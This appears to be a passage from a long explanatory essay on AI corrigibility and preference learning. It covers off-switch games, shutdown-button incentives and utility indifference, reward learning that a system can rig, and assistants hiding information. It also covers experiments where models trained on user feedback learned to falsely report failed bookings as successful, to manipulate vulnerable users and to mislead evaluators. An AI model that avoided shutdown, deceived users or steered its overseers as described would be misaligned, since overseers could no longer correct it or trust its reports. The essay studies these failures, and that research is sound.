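There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The robot then believes that the risky option is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it ignores her advice. When θ is 1, she loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, which lowers her average result by 2.5. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so no advice can make the game worth playing.

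Carey then tried to repair the game with a shutdown button.

| Repair | What happens |
|---|---|
| Add a button that the robot may ignore | the faulty robot ignores it, because it expects more from carrying on |
| Hard-code the robot to obey the button | she recommends the safe option, stops a robot that takes the risky one, and gets 0.9 on average |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the button works | the faulty robot goes round it |
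| Add a large reward for shutting down | sound and faulty robots both shut down, and she gets nothing |
| Make the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot expects from carrying on | the faulty robot accepts the button if avoiding it costs a little, and avoids it if that gains a little |

Russell's reply works in this game if the robot has some doubt about the sign. Suppose it gives the minus sign a 10% chance and expects mistaken advice 0.5% of the time. When the person recommends the safe option, the robot becomes 91% sure that the risky one would leave her 50 worse off, and it follows her advice. But somebody had to anticipate that error. Carey argued that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that the calculations for this are far too large to carry out. Real systems would rely on shortcuts, any of which might contain a mistake.

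### What blind obedience costs

A robot that follows every order would avoid these failures. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows what people would give up by using one. In the paper's model, a person gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot uses her orders to estimate how much she values each feature of an action.

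"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never errs, each order is the best action under every set of values that still fits the evidence, so the robot cannot improve on it. If she sometimes errs, a robot that has learned her values can recognise the bad orders, and in the long run it follows only the good ones. The worse her judgement, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it takes longer to learn her values because her orders are noisier evidence.

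All this assumes the robot's list of features is complete. In simulations with a person who cared about ten features, robots that lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still eventually gained the full benefit of acting independently.

An assistant that scores more features has more ways to find a person's orders reasonable. Suppose Ana's assistant scores her evenings only on sleep and videos, and at eleven she tells it to stop the videos but leave the lights on until one. No weighting of sleep and videos makes that the best evening, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake and turns off the lights. If it also scored how much time Ana has to herself, the order would make sense.

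Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. They used a robot that adopts whichever values make the person's orders most likely. Such a robot follows its first order if at least one set of values would make that order best. So they gave it a trial period in which it obeyed ten orders no matter what and checked whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it would often have refused, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. This robot did better than one without a trial period when features were missing, and just as well when none were. In Ana's case, the trial could miss the problem, because the missing feature might not matter on any of ten ordinary evenings.

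The trial period can miss another kind of fault. In another of Carey's examples, a person repeatedly picks the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats the two as the same. The robot predicts all her choices correctly and passes the trial. Once it acts for itself, it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, it will always ignore shutdown orders.

A system might even lose a feature it once had. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a system that modifies itself to score well on a narrow measure may discard concepts such as consent or harm because they seem redundant. Corrections involving those concepts would then look to the system like noise or isolated exceptions. The paper does not claim to have shown this in deployed systems.

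### Correcting a robot that is already sure

Even when the true goal is on the robot's list, the person may be unable to communicate it in time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with toy blocks. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each place one more, with the person going first. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

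The person wants A, so she places her block at the side. Somebody who wanted A would always do this, and somebody who wanted B would do it half the time. If the robot gave A a probability of *b* beforehand, it now gives it

2*b* / (1 + *b*)

When *b* is below one third, the result is below one half, so the robot places its block on top and completes B. If she places her block on top instead, the robot takes that as proof that she wants B and also completes B. So once the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, neither of her moves can stop it. Better judgement would not help her, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

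Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that she chooses her move partly to inform it. A person who wanted B could have made that clear by placing her block on top, so the robot concludes from a block at the side that she wants A. One move is then enough to correct the robot, however sure it was before.

The method needs a separate signal for each goal, and giving a signal must not leave the person worse off. She must also use the same code as the robot. Someone who wants B but puts her block at the side without thinking gets A. Earlier critics raised similar worries, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that such a robot at least gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That helps someone who has learned how the robot interprets her actions, but probably not a new user.

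### When a request carries information

Perfect reasoning on both sides does not guarantee deference either. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied an assistant and a rational person who want the same thing but know different facts. In their main example, she wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

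| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell from its request which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she approves it on 2.0 and refuses it on 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best they can do. If the assistant always asked, she would therefore get 0.75 less per job on average.

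In a second version of the game, the assistant defers less when the person is better informed. The operating system now has three equally likely versions, and there are two types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for her to approve only on 2.0, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, she can make very good decisions about code B, approving it on 1.1 and refusing it on 1.0, but only if she knows the code is B. She can infer this from a request only if the assistant does not ask about A. So the best plan is now for the assistant to run A without asking, for an average of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it still asked every time. Seeing the whole number makes it more valuable for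 her to know which code a request is about, so the assistant asks less often.

If the assistant can tell Ana everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her without any loss. Telling her only part of it may not be enough. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which allowing the assistant one extra message changes it from always asking to almost never asking. These games last a single round and assume no penalty for asking questions, and Garber and colleagues do not know how often such cases arise in practice. They also point out that the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about. If Ana values being consulted, for example, she may not prefer the plan with the highest payoff.

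### Deference that does not rest on the estimate

If a system's reason to defer can disappear as it learns, designers may want to base deference on something other than the system's estimate of what people want. One approach is to make the system indifferent to being stopped. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system with explosives attached and a person in another room with a finger on the detonator. A very capable system would try to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it were indifferent to being stopped, it would have no reason to try.

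Soares and colleagues showed why the indifference has to be exact. Suppose normal work is worth 10 to a system, shutting down on request is worth *c*, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. The system can sacrifice 1 unit of its normal work to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

| What the system does | Expected value | When *c* = 5 | When *c* = 10 | When *c* = 15 |
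|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the programmers alone | 5 + 0.5*c* | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Discourages them from pressing | 8.1 + 0.1*c* | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Provokes them into pressing | 0.9 + 0.9*c* | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

If the compensation *c* is too low, the system interferes with the button, and if *c* is too high, it may misbehave on purpose so that somebody presses it. Setting *c* to 10, the value of normal work, removes both incentives. A later article, also called *utility indifference*, warns that a version that recalculates *c* automatically is flawed because its formula subtracts the value of the shutdown goal.

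*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) explains that an indifferent system also plans as if nobody will ever order a shutdown. It therefore has no reason to keep the button working or to maintain other equipment that only a shutdown would use, and it may hand work to other programs that nobody can stop. Under a variant called causal indifference, the system plans both for a shutdown and for continued operation, while ignoring its own influence on which one occurs. It then has a reason to stay ready for a shutdown, but still has no reason to keep people properly informed.

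Carey and Everitt also distinguish shutdown-aligned systems from shutdown-instructable ones. A shutdown-aligned system stops whenever people would be better off if it did, whether or not they ask. A shutdown-instructable system obeys every order to stop, makes sure that the person gives the order whenever she has reason to, and can stop at any time without leaving her worse off than some neutral level. They proved that a shutdown-instructable system will, on average, leave her at least that well off.

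Carey and Everitt list four conditions under which assistance games achieve alignment. Ana's assistant would have trouble meeting most of them.

| Condition | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|
| It knows the person's values from what it has observed | several sets of values fit the same evenings |
| It controls whether it shuts down | probably true, unless it has passed tasks to other services |
| She never orders a shutdown without need | she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
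| It knows everything she has observed | it may not know that her father has just phoned in distress |

Even if all four held, she might not be in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she tells it, but still works out what she wants and shuts down at the right moments. This chatbot passes the test for alignment, but if she changed her mind and simply wanted it to obey her, she would be worse off than with no chatbot at all.

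Instructability protects her from that, but somebody has to supervise the system constantly. Carey and Everitt's method for building such a system also requires knowing what people value, which is what the inference stage is meant to determine. The definition still permits some manipulation. For example, a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided they were better off overall.

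*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives in order: deference, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that nothing lower on the list can outweigh deference. For example, if task rewards lie between −1 and 1, the weights could be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. A system that acts instead of waiting for permission then loses 14 points on deference and gains at most 13 from the other objectives (8 on truthfulness, 3 on avoiding irreversible effects and 2 on the task). It therefore waits, however confident it is and however unreliable the person may be.

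Such a system would never take away Ana's veto. But it would ask every time, so it would give up the 0.75 per job in the file-deletion game and the 0.62 a night when the lock is in fact 98% safe. The paper also proves that a system can be fully open to correction and still do more harm than good. To rule this out, the paper assumes an overseer who always presses the switch when stopping looks better than continuing. The system also has to learn what counts as truthful or irreversible, and the larger its errors in learning this, the weaker the proven limit on its failures. Soares and colleagues had earlier objected to penalizing deception in a system that still gains by deceiving, because the system would search for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception missed. Ranking the objectives reduces the incentive to deceive, but the definition can still miss some ways of misleading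 people.

Carey preferred to make the trusted part as small as possible. A simple shutdown module, whose code people could check rigorously, would override the rest of the system, so it would still work if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions were all wrong. The rest of the system would need to have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it. Carey thought such systems were feasible but did not describe one.

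Developers of chat models have used written priorities instead. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, and so tries to keep Claude's deference independent of its own estimate of what people would want. But a model has to learn this priority in training, along with everything else people want from it. *Core Safety Values* argues that training methods that combine all norms into one learned score cannot guarantee that obedience will take priority when the norms conflict.

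A system that defers regardless of what it believes will also defer to people who are careless, mistaken or malicious. Carey and Everitt accept that designers must sometimes limit users' control because users may make harmful requests, and that even democratic control would not rule out inappropriate ones. Orders to do something are usually much more dangerous than orders to stop. Someone who can direct Ana's assistant might lock her out of her own accounts, but someone who can only stop it can do little harm with it. An abrupt shutdown could still be dangerous in some cases, such as Carey and Everitt's example of a system that runs an electricity network, which should instead hand control back in an orderly way.

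For Ana's videos, obeying a stop order is less risky than overruling it. If she refuses a good lock, she loses the 10 it would have brought her that night. If the assistant wrongly overrules her, she loses 20, and may lose it again every night until she finds a way to turn the assistant off.

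## How a system can change the preferences it learns from

An assistant can obey every order Ana gives and still influence which orders she gives. It chooses which videos to show her, when to ask her questions and how to word its suggestions, and these decisions can affect the choices and corrections it learns from. Her ratings can therefore rise because the assistant has become better at meeting her preferences, or because her preferences have shifted toward what it already provides.

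A system can change a user's preferences without the company or the program planning it. Suppose a company tries two versions of the assistant on similar users for six months and keeps whichever has the higher average rating at the end. One version serves the tastes people arrived with, and its users give it a 6. The other plays more short clips, which people slowly get used to, and by the end they give it a 7, so the company keeps that version. Training by trial and error makes this kind of selection many times, based on much smaller differences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that a system trained to collect reward over time has to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, and a user's preferences are part of those surroundings.

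### Plan A and plan B

Suppose the assistant can offer Ana two plans for the coming months. Plan A leaves her evenings as they are, while Plan B would change her and therefore the ratings she gives.

| Who is judging | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 6 | 3 |
| Ana after plan B | 6 | 9 |

The assistant should choose plan A if Ana's present self decides and plan B if her later self does. Averaging their scores doesn't help much, because the result depends on the weight *w* given to the later self, and the table gives no basis for choosing it. Plan B scores 3 + 6*w*, which beats plan A's 6 only when *w* is above one half.

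Suppose plan B is an evening course in astronomy. Ana expects to find it dull, and for the first few weeks she does, but after some months she looks forward to it and thinks her old evenings were rather empty. Most people would probably trust the later Ana, who knows something the present Ana does not. Suppose instead that plan B is a feed of clips that adjusts itself to hold her attention. At first it irritates her, but after some months she would hate to give it up. Here the present Ana seems the better judge, even though the numbers are the same as for the astronomy course.

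Carroll and colleagues describe two cases with the same structure. In one, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want, but once he believes them he wants more. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa, which she doesn't want while she is tired but is glad of once she has some energy. In both cases, the unchanged person rates the system's influence at −100 and being left alone at 10, while the changed person rates the influence at 100 and being left alone at −100. A formula that uses only these numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike.

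Ana may have views about the change itself that the ratings leave out, such as wanting to become someone who knows the night sky and not wanting to depend on a feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate such cases, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant. The ratings also may not share a scale, since a 9 from the later Ana need not mean more than a 6 from the present one. Most people would ask how the change happens, including whether she knew about it in advance, whether it works by giving her reasons she can examine, and how easily she could stop, but an assistant that stores only ratings has no record of any of this.

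### Which Ana should judge

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives a designer might choose when preferences can change. To apply them to Ana, suppose her ratings are monthly, plan B changes her after the first month, she would stay as she is if left alone, and plan A counts as doing nothing.

| Objective | Who judges | Choice for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana as she is in each month | B, if the plan lasts at least three months | rewards changing people when the gain lasts long enough |
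| Final reward | Ana as she is at the end | B | ignores every earlier Ana |
| Initial reward | Ana as she is now | A | locks in present preferences, and can still change her |
| Natural shifts reward | Ana as she would have become without the system | A | gives up on helping her improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana in each month, using only plans that leave her preferences on their natural course | A | may leave the system with almost nothing to do |
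| Myopic reward | Ana now, looking one step ahead | A | misses later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | one Ana whom somebody selects as the right judge | A or B | somebody has to select her |
| Unambiguous desirability | every Ana she could become, each with a veto | A | often permits only doing nothing |

The three months in the first row come from adding up her ratings. Over two months, the plans tie, with 3 + 9 = 12 for plan B and 6 + 6 = 12 for plan A. Over three months, plan B leads by 21 to 18.

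Several of these objectives resemble methods in use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, since each click records what the user wants at that moment. Training a chat model on people's ratings of finished answers comes closer to final reward, which gives the model credit for anything that leads the rater to approve of the answer by the end.

A system can change a person's preferences without persuading her. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot play a cooking game, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job she does most. She starts out preferring to carry plates. But each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximises her enjoyment at each moment therefore has a reason to stand in front of the plates until she gives up and fetches onions.

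Freezing the target at her initial preferences means the robot gets no credit for giving her new tastes, but it also gives the robot a reason to keep her away from the onions, in case she starts to like them. If Ana's assistant learned its target during a bad month, it would keep serving the preferences she had then. Relearning the target every so often might not help, because if Ana already depended on the feed, she would just ask for more of it.

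A frozen target doesn't even prevent the system from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI system could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he rates every later moment at −10.

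Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to change people and creates others. Slow ways of changing people become impossible or not worth the effort. But a misleading headline is often the best way to get the next click, and a system that plans only one step ahead ignores the trust it will lose. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They also proved that long horizons can create an incentive to change people, in a simple setting where a system can change a person once and irreversibly. If the changed person's long-run average rating would be higher than any the unchanged person could give, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always make the change. Plan B meets that condition, because the changed person's average is 9 and the unchanged person's is at most 6.

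Two-stage oversight belongs in the row for privileged reward because it selects one judge, the Ana who has reflected carefully with good information. This choice is reasonable and could distinguish the course from the feed if she would endorse one and reject the other after learning how each works. But the assistant has to estimate her views from the actual Ana, whom it influences every evening. When the order of her reflections affects her conclusions, the assistant may influence that order too.

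### Approval afterwards

It is tempting to test for manipulation by asking people later whether they approve. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, include such a test in a formal sketch of how to govern changing preferences. If τ is everything that happened and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, the requirement is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied she is, looking back, and ε is the dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. They call this reflective endorsement. It protects Ana from plans she would regret, which matters a lot for late nights. But both versions of plan B pass, since the later Ana gives each a 9. An influence that left her with no doubts at all would pass most easily. So approval at the end can't serve as endorsement in the sense that two-stage oversight needs unless something else shows that the approval is her own.

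Kanwal and Tran do not rely on this test alone. They also limit how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy, such as leaving her alone. At each time *t* they measure the gap

Δ(*t*) = distance between her average preferences under the system and under the baseline

and they cap both the gap at each moment and its sum over time. If we describe Ana's preferences by her rating of plan B alone, the gap after the change is 9 − 3 = 6. A cap of 2 would block the feed, and it would block the astronomy course as well.

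They suggest choosing a baseline that suits the context. For example, a designer might compare an educational system with a human tutor. If a tutor would have changed Ana as much, the gap is zero and the course is allowed. This gives a sensible answer, but only because someone has already decided that plan B is education.

The formula has two other problems. The cap on each moment limits how far preferences can move, though Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change. With a cap of 2, the system may move Ana's rating by 1.9 overnight but may not move it by 3 even over ten years. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The measure also compares averages, so a system that is equally likely to raise or lower her rating by 3 has a gap of zero. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging would fix this.

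Another of their constraints forbids a system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that her preferences depend on, which would rule out a feed that works by misleading her. A further constraint limits conflict between her momentary wants, goals, identity and values. The feed would fail if she wanted another clip while still thinking of herself as someone who gets up early, but it would pass again once it had changed that self-image too. Kanwal and Tran have not tested any of this, and they leave the measures, the limits and the baseline open.

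### Learning that a system can steer

A system can also steer what it learns without changing the person, by choosing which evidence to collect. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied systems that learn a reward function while acting on it. In their main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the first answer as final. Banking brings easier rewards, worth 10 compared with 1 for medicine. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can control the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

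They define two properties that a good learning process might have. Write *h* for everything the system does and observes, and μ for the way the world is. A process is uninfluenceable if

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. In words, the world determines the right reward function *R*, and the system's actions can only help it find out which world it is in. A process is unriggable if the system's actions cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are still open to abuse. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black and rewards it for winning on that side. Before the toss, the program may swap the reward so that it is paid when its opponent wins. Each goal remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the program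 will make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

The researchers tested the career example on a small grid containing a pile of money, a stethoscope and the two parents, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step. A standard learner treated the answer from the first parent it asked as final, and stayed evenly divided if it asked neither. A second learner aimed for whatever the mother would have said if it had followed a fixed plan of going straight to her, which the researchers treated as the correct goal.

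| What the parents would say | What the standard learner did | Its own score | Its score on the correct goal | Second learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | went to the mother for an answer it could already predict, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | avoided both parents and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
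| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Armstrong and colleagues also proved that whenever a process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the system accept a loss under every reward function it might learn. For example, if asking the mother brought a penalty of 1 under both careers, the child would still ask her, because doing so would score 9 and asking the father would score 1.

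Ana's assistant could choose in the same way between her wish at breakfast for more sleep and her wish late in the evening for another video. If it treated the first answer it heard as her aim, and could score well more easily when that aim was watching videos, it would do best by asking late. Or it might never ask her, like the learner that avoided both parents.

The second learner illustrates a general fix, which is to aim at what the person would have said if the system had not interfered. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling a system to maximise the reward that somebody would have written down and put in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what the person would have written.

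The repair has a serious drawback for two-stage oversight. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an unriggable one requires a lot of rigorous work in advance. Ana's corrections are modifications of this kind. Removing them would protect the estimate from the assistant's influence, but Ana could no longer fix the estimate's errors.

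Separating obeying from learning would partly solve this. Ana's override could take effect at once, while the assistant bases its estimate of her aims mostly on evidence it hasn't influenced, such as her evenings before she installed it or a fortnight with it switched off. This would reduce the assistant's incentive to steer her, but the older evidence may be out of date if Ana has since changed for good reasons of her own. Evidence from a fortnight off may not be entirely free of the assistant's influence either, because she keeps any new habits. The assistant could also still influence whether she overrides it.

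### What the person gets to see

People can correct only what they notice, so a system can also affect its evidence by changing what they see. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, asked whether an assistant that shares a person's goals exactly would ever interfere with her observations. They define interference as taking an action when another would have had the same effects and given her strictly more information. They found three reasons why even such an assistant might do this.

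One reason an assistant might hide information is to pass on something it knows. Suppose a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program. Some are unavailable, and some of the available ones won't work with her other software. Only the assistant knows which ones work, and it can't tell her, but it can hide versions from the list. Its best plan is to hide the ones that won't work. Each act of hiding removes information, but if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always a best joint plan without interference, if we judge interference by the assistant's whole policy and the person knows that policy. If the assistant can send her messages freely, it doesn't need to hide anything.

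Another reason for the assistant to deceive her is to find out what she wants. Suppose she cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics and very little about its brand, and only two computers without graphics hardware are free. The assistant would learn nothing useful from her choice between them. So it makes one look like a graphics machine, sees whether she picks it, and uses what it learns to serve her better when scheduling later jobs. This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers and the two can exchange messages freely.

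The third reason is that she makes mistakes. In their example, a person chooses between two settings, one worth nothing and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much, and a short summary tells her only which is better. With the noisily rational formula and β at 1, the results are:

- with the summary, she expects 4 from the better setting, picks it 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average;
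- with the manual, she picks it 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, and gets 3.86 on average.

So the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual, though only if she really does choose more carelessly when less is at stake.

Emmons and colleagues then simulated a person choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. She could see one number for every product, and the assistant could see the other number for some of them. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid made the result worse. The best number of products to hide rose with how much the assistant knew, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what she knew about it. When she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her.

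An assistant that rates Ana's judgement as poor at half past eleven therefore has an incentive to hide the next video rather than ask her about it. She benefits if the assistant is right, but if it is wrong, she can't object to a choice she never saw, and the assistant gets no evidence that it misjudged her. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they hide something and let users reverse it. That would be easy to build for a list of videos, but much harder for an agent that summarises hours of work in one paragraph, because the summary leaves out almost everything.

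### Models that learn from approval

These models show what a system would have reason to do. In 2024, experiments began to show language models learning such behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. The 128,000 opening prompts covered four kinds of conversation: support with personal problems, booking tickets, advice about risky decisions, and politics. After each round of training, the updated model talked to simulated users again, and the rounds continued until user satisfaction stopped rising.

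Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool failed, but users could not see this and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea anyway. In the support conversations, it learned to encourage habits that users wanted to indulge.

Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the users vulnerable, meaning that these users would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their background and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly reveal this. The vulnerable users may have been unrealistically easy to spot, though, because the researchers had a language model write backgrounds that hinted at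 gullibility or dependence.

The experiment is better evidence that models exploit weaknesses than that they change preferences. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and nobody measured what a real person wanted a month later. The advice conversations come closest to showing a change in preferences. Users in them were unsure about doing something risky. Those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

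The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

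In some cases, a more promising remedy is to limit the channels through which a model can influence people. If the booking site sent its error message straight to the user, the model would gain little by lying about it, though it could still talk the user out of the trip. Kanwal and Tran's sketch separates what a system does from how it presents information and asks for input, and leaves the presentation to designers and institutions. For Ana, people could write the assistant's questions and fix when it asks them, so that training can't adjust the wording until she gives convenient answers. The fixed wording would still have effects, as in any interview, but they would not grow stronger with every update. The videos would also remain a channel of influence, which could not be closed without taking away her assistant.

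Real evaluators can reward the wrong thing too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes training after which people approved of a model's answers more often, though the answers were not correct more often. The researchers also trained a model on actual correctness and had people evaluate its answers to 160 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The increase in wrong answers that people accepted was also much smaller than after training on the flawed reward. So the flawed reward, rather than the training method, seems to have been the main cause. This remedy requires known correct answers, which nobody has for what Ana would want on reflection.

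### Conversations with real users

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites more recent evidence from an Anthropic study of real conversations with its model Claude. The study found patterns of disempowerment, in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less in line with reality, yet the users rated these conversations favourably. Such ratings would mislead an assistant that learns from approval. Conversations alone can't show how the same people would have changed without the chatbot, since some may have been drifting already, so the study is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the changes than that users rated the conversations favourably.

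Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on sycophancy, which found that chatbots approved of users' behaviour more often than human judges did in the same situations, and that users preferred and trusted the more flattering models. An assistant that asked Ana which version of itself she would rather keep might therefore learn which one flatters her more. It would be better to ask her about particular evenings and to compare her answers with those of people who had used a less agreeable version.

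### When the overseer gets worse

A system can also weaken people's ability to correct it, even if their aims stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening to people who supervise AI agents. They base this on a review of other research, starting from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare moments when they have to step in.

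Agents add difficulties of their own because they produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and ask for permission so often that people start approving requests without much attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The older findings on automation are solid, but the evidence on agents is newer and relies partly on self-reports, and nobody yet knows how large or lasting the effects are.

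In the off-switch calculation, asking Ana about the lock was worth 6.8 when she erred 10% of the time, and locking without asking was worth 4. If a year of approving the assistant's suggestions raises her error rate to 40%, asking is worth only 3.2, so the assistant does better by locking without asking. The calculation is correct, but the assistant would stop consulting Ana because of a decline in her judgment that it had helped cause.

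Poor oversight can also get into the training data. A tired reviewer may approve a confident summary that an alert one would question. If developers count approvals from both as success, training favours confident summaries that people can skim, and these make the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not claim to have measured it.

Some of their remedies are meant to preserve people's judgement. Reviewers can write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, and can regularly do the task without help. Organisations can rotate reviewers and avoid rewarding them for speed. However, users may dislike a system designed to make them rely on it less.

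Other remedies measure whether the oversight still works. An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them, or check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers might use the data for other purposes.

At home, Ana could agree to a milder version. Once a month, the assistant might propose something she would plainly refuse, such as giving up her place in the chess league, with a safeguard so that saying yes has no effect. If she approved it without reading, the assistant should treat her recent approvals as weak evidence of what she wants. It should also ask her fewer questions and save them for times when she is paying attention, rather than conclude that it no longer needs to ask.

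## How to test the two stages, separately and together

A planted proposal once a month would show whether Ana still reads what she approves, but not whether the assistant is right about her considered aims. Nobody can observe the evening Ana would have chosen after careful, informed reflection, so a tester has to compare the assistant's estimate with something else.

### Four yardsticks

A tester can look up a person's aims only if the person is simulated. A researcher gives a simulated person a reward function and some biases, lets the system watch her, and checks whether it recovers the reward function. The researcher knows the correct answer exactly, but the test covers only the psychology that the researcher thought to include. For example, a simulated Ana who discounts the future too steeply still has one settled reward function, so a perfect score on her doesn't show how well the system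 would do with someone whose conclusions depend on where she starts reflecting.

Testers can check whether simulated people behave like real ones. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated Minecraft players with people who were building houses. After three minutes, real people had completed 25% of a house. Two simulated players that planned almost optimally had completed about 80%, and the assistants trained with them did worst. Another simulated player, which had learned only to copy people's moves, predicted individual moves well but had completed just 9%. A player that combined copying with planning reached 26%. Testers therefore need to check both a simulated person's individual choices and where those choices lead. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) describes a study that put real people in the user's role on a shopping task to validate the simulated user. But testers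 can't check a simulated person's considered aims this way, because they would need to know a real person's.

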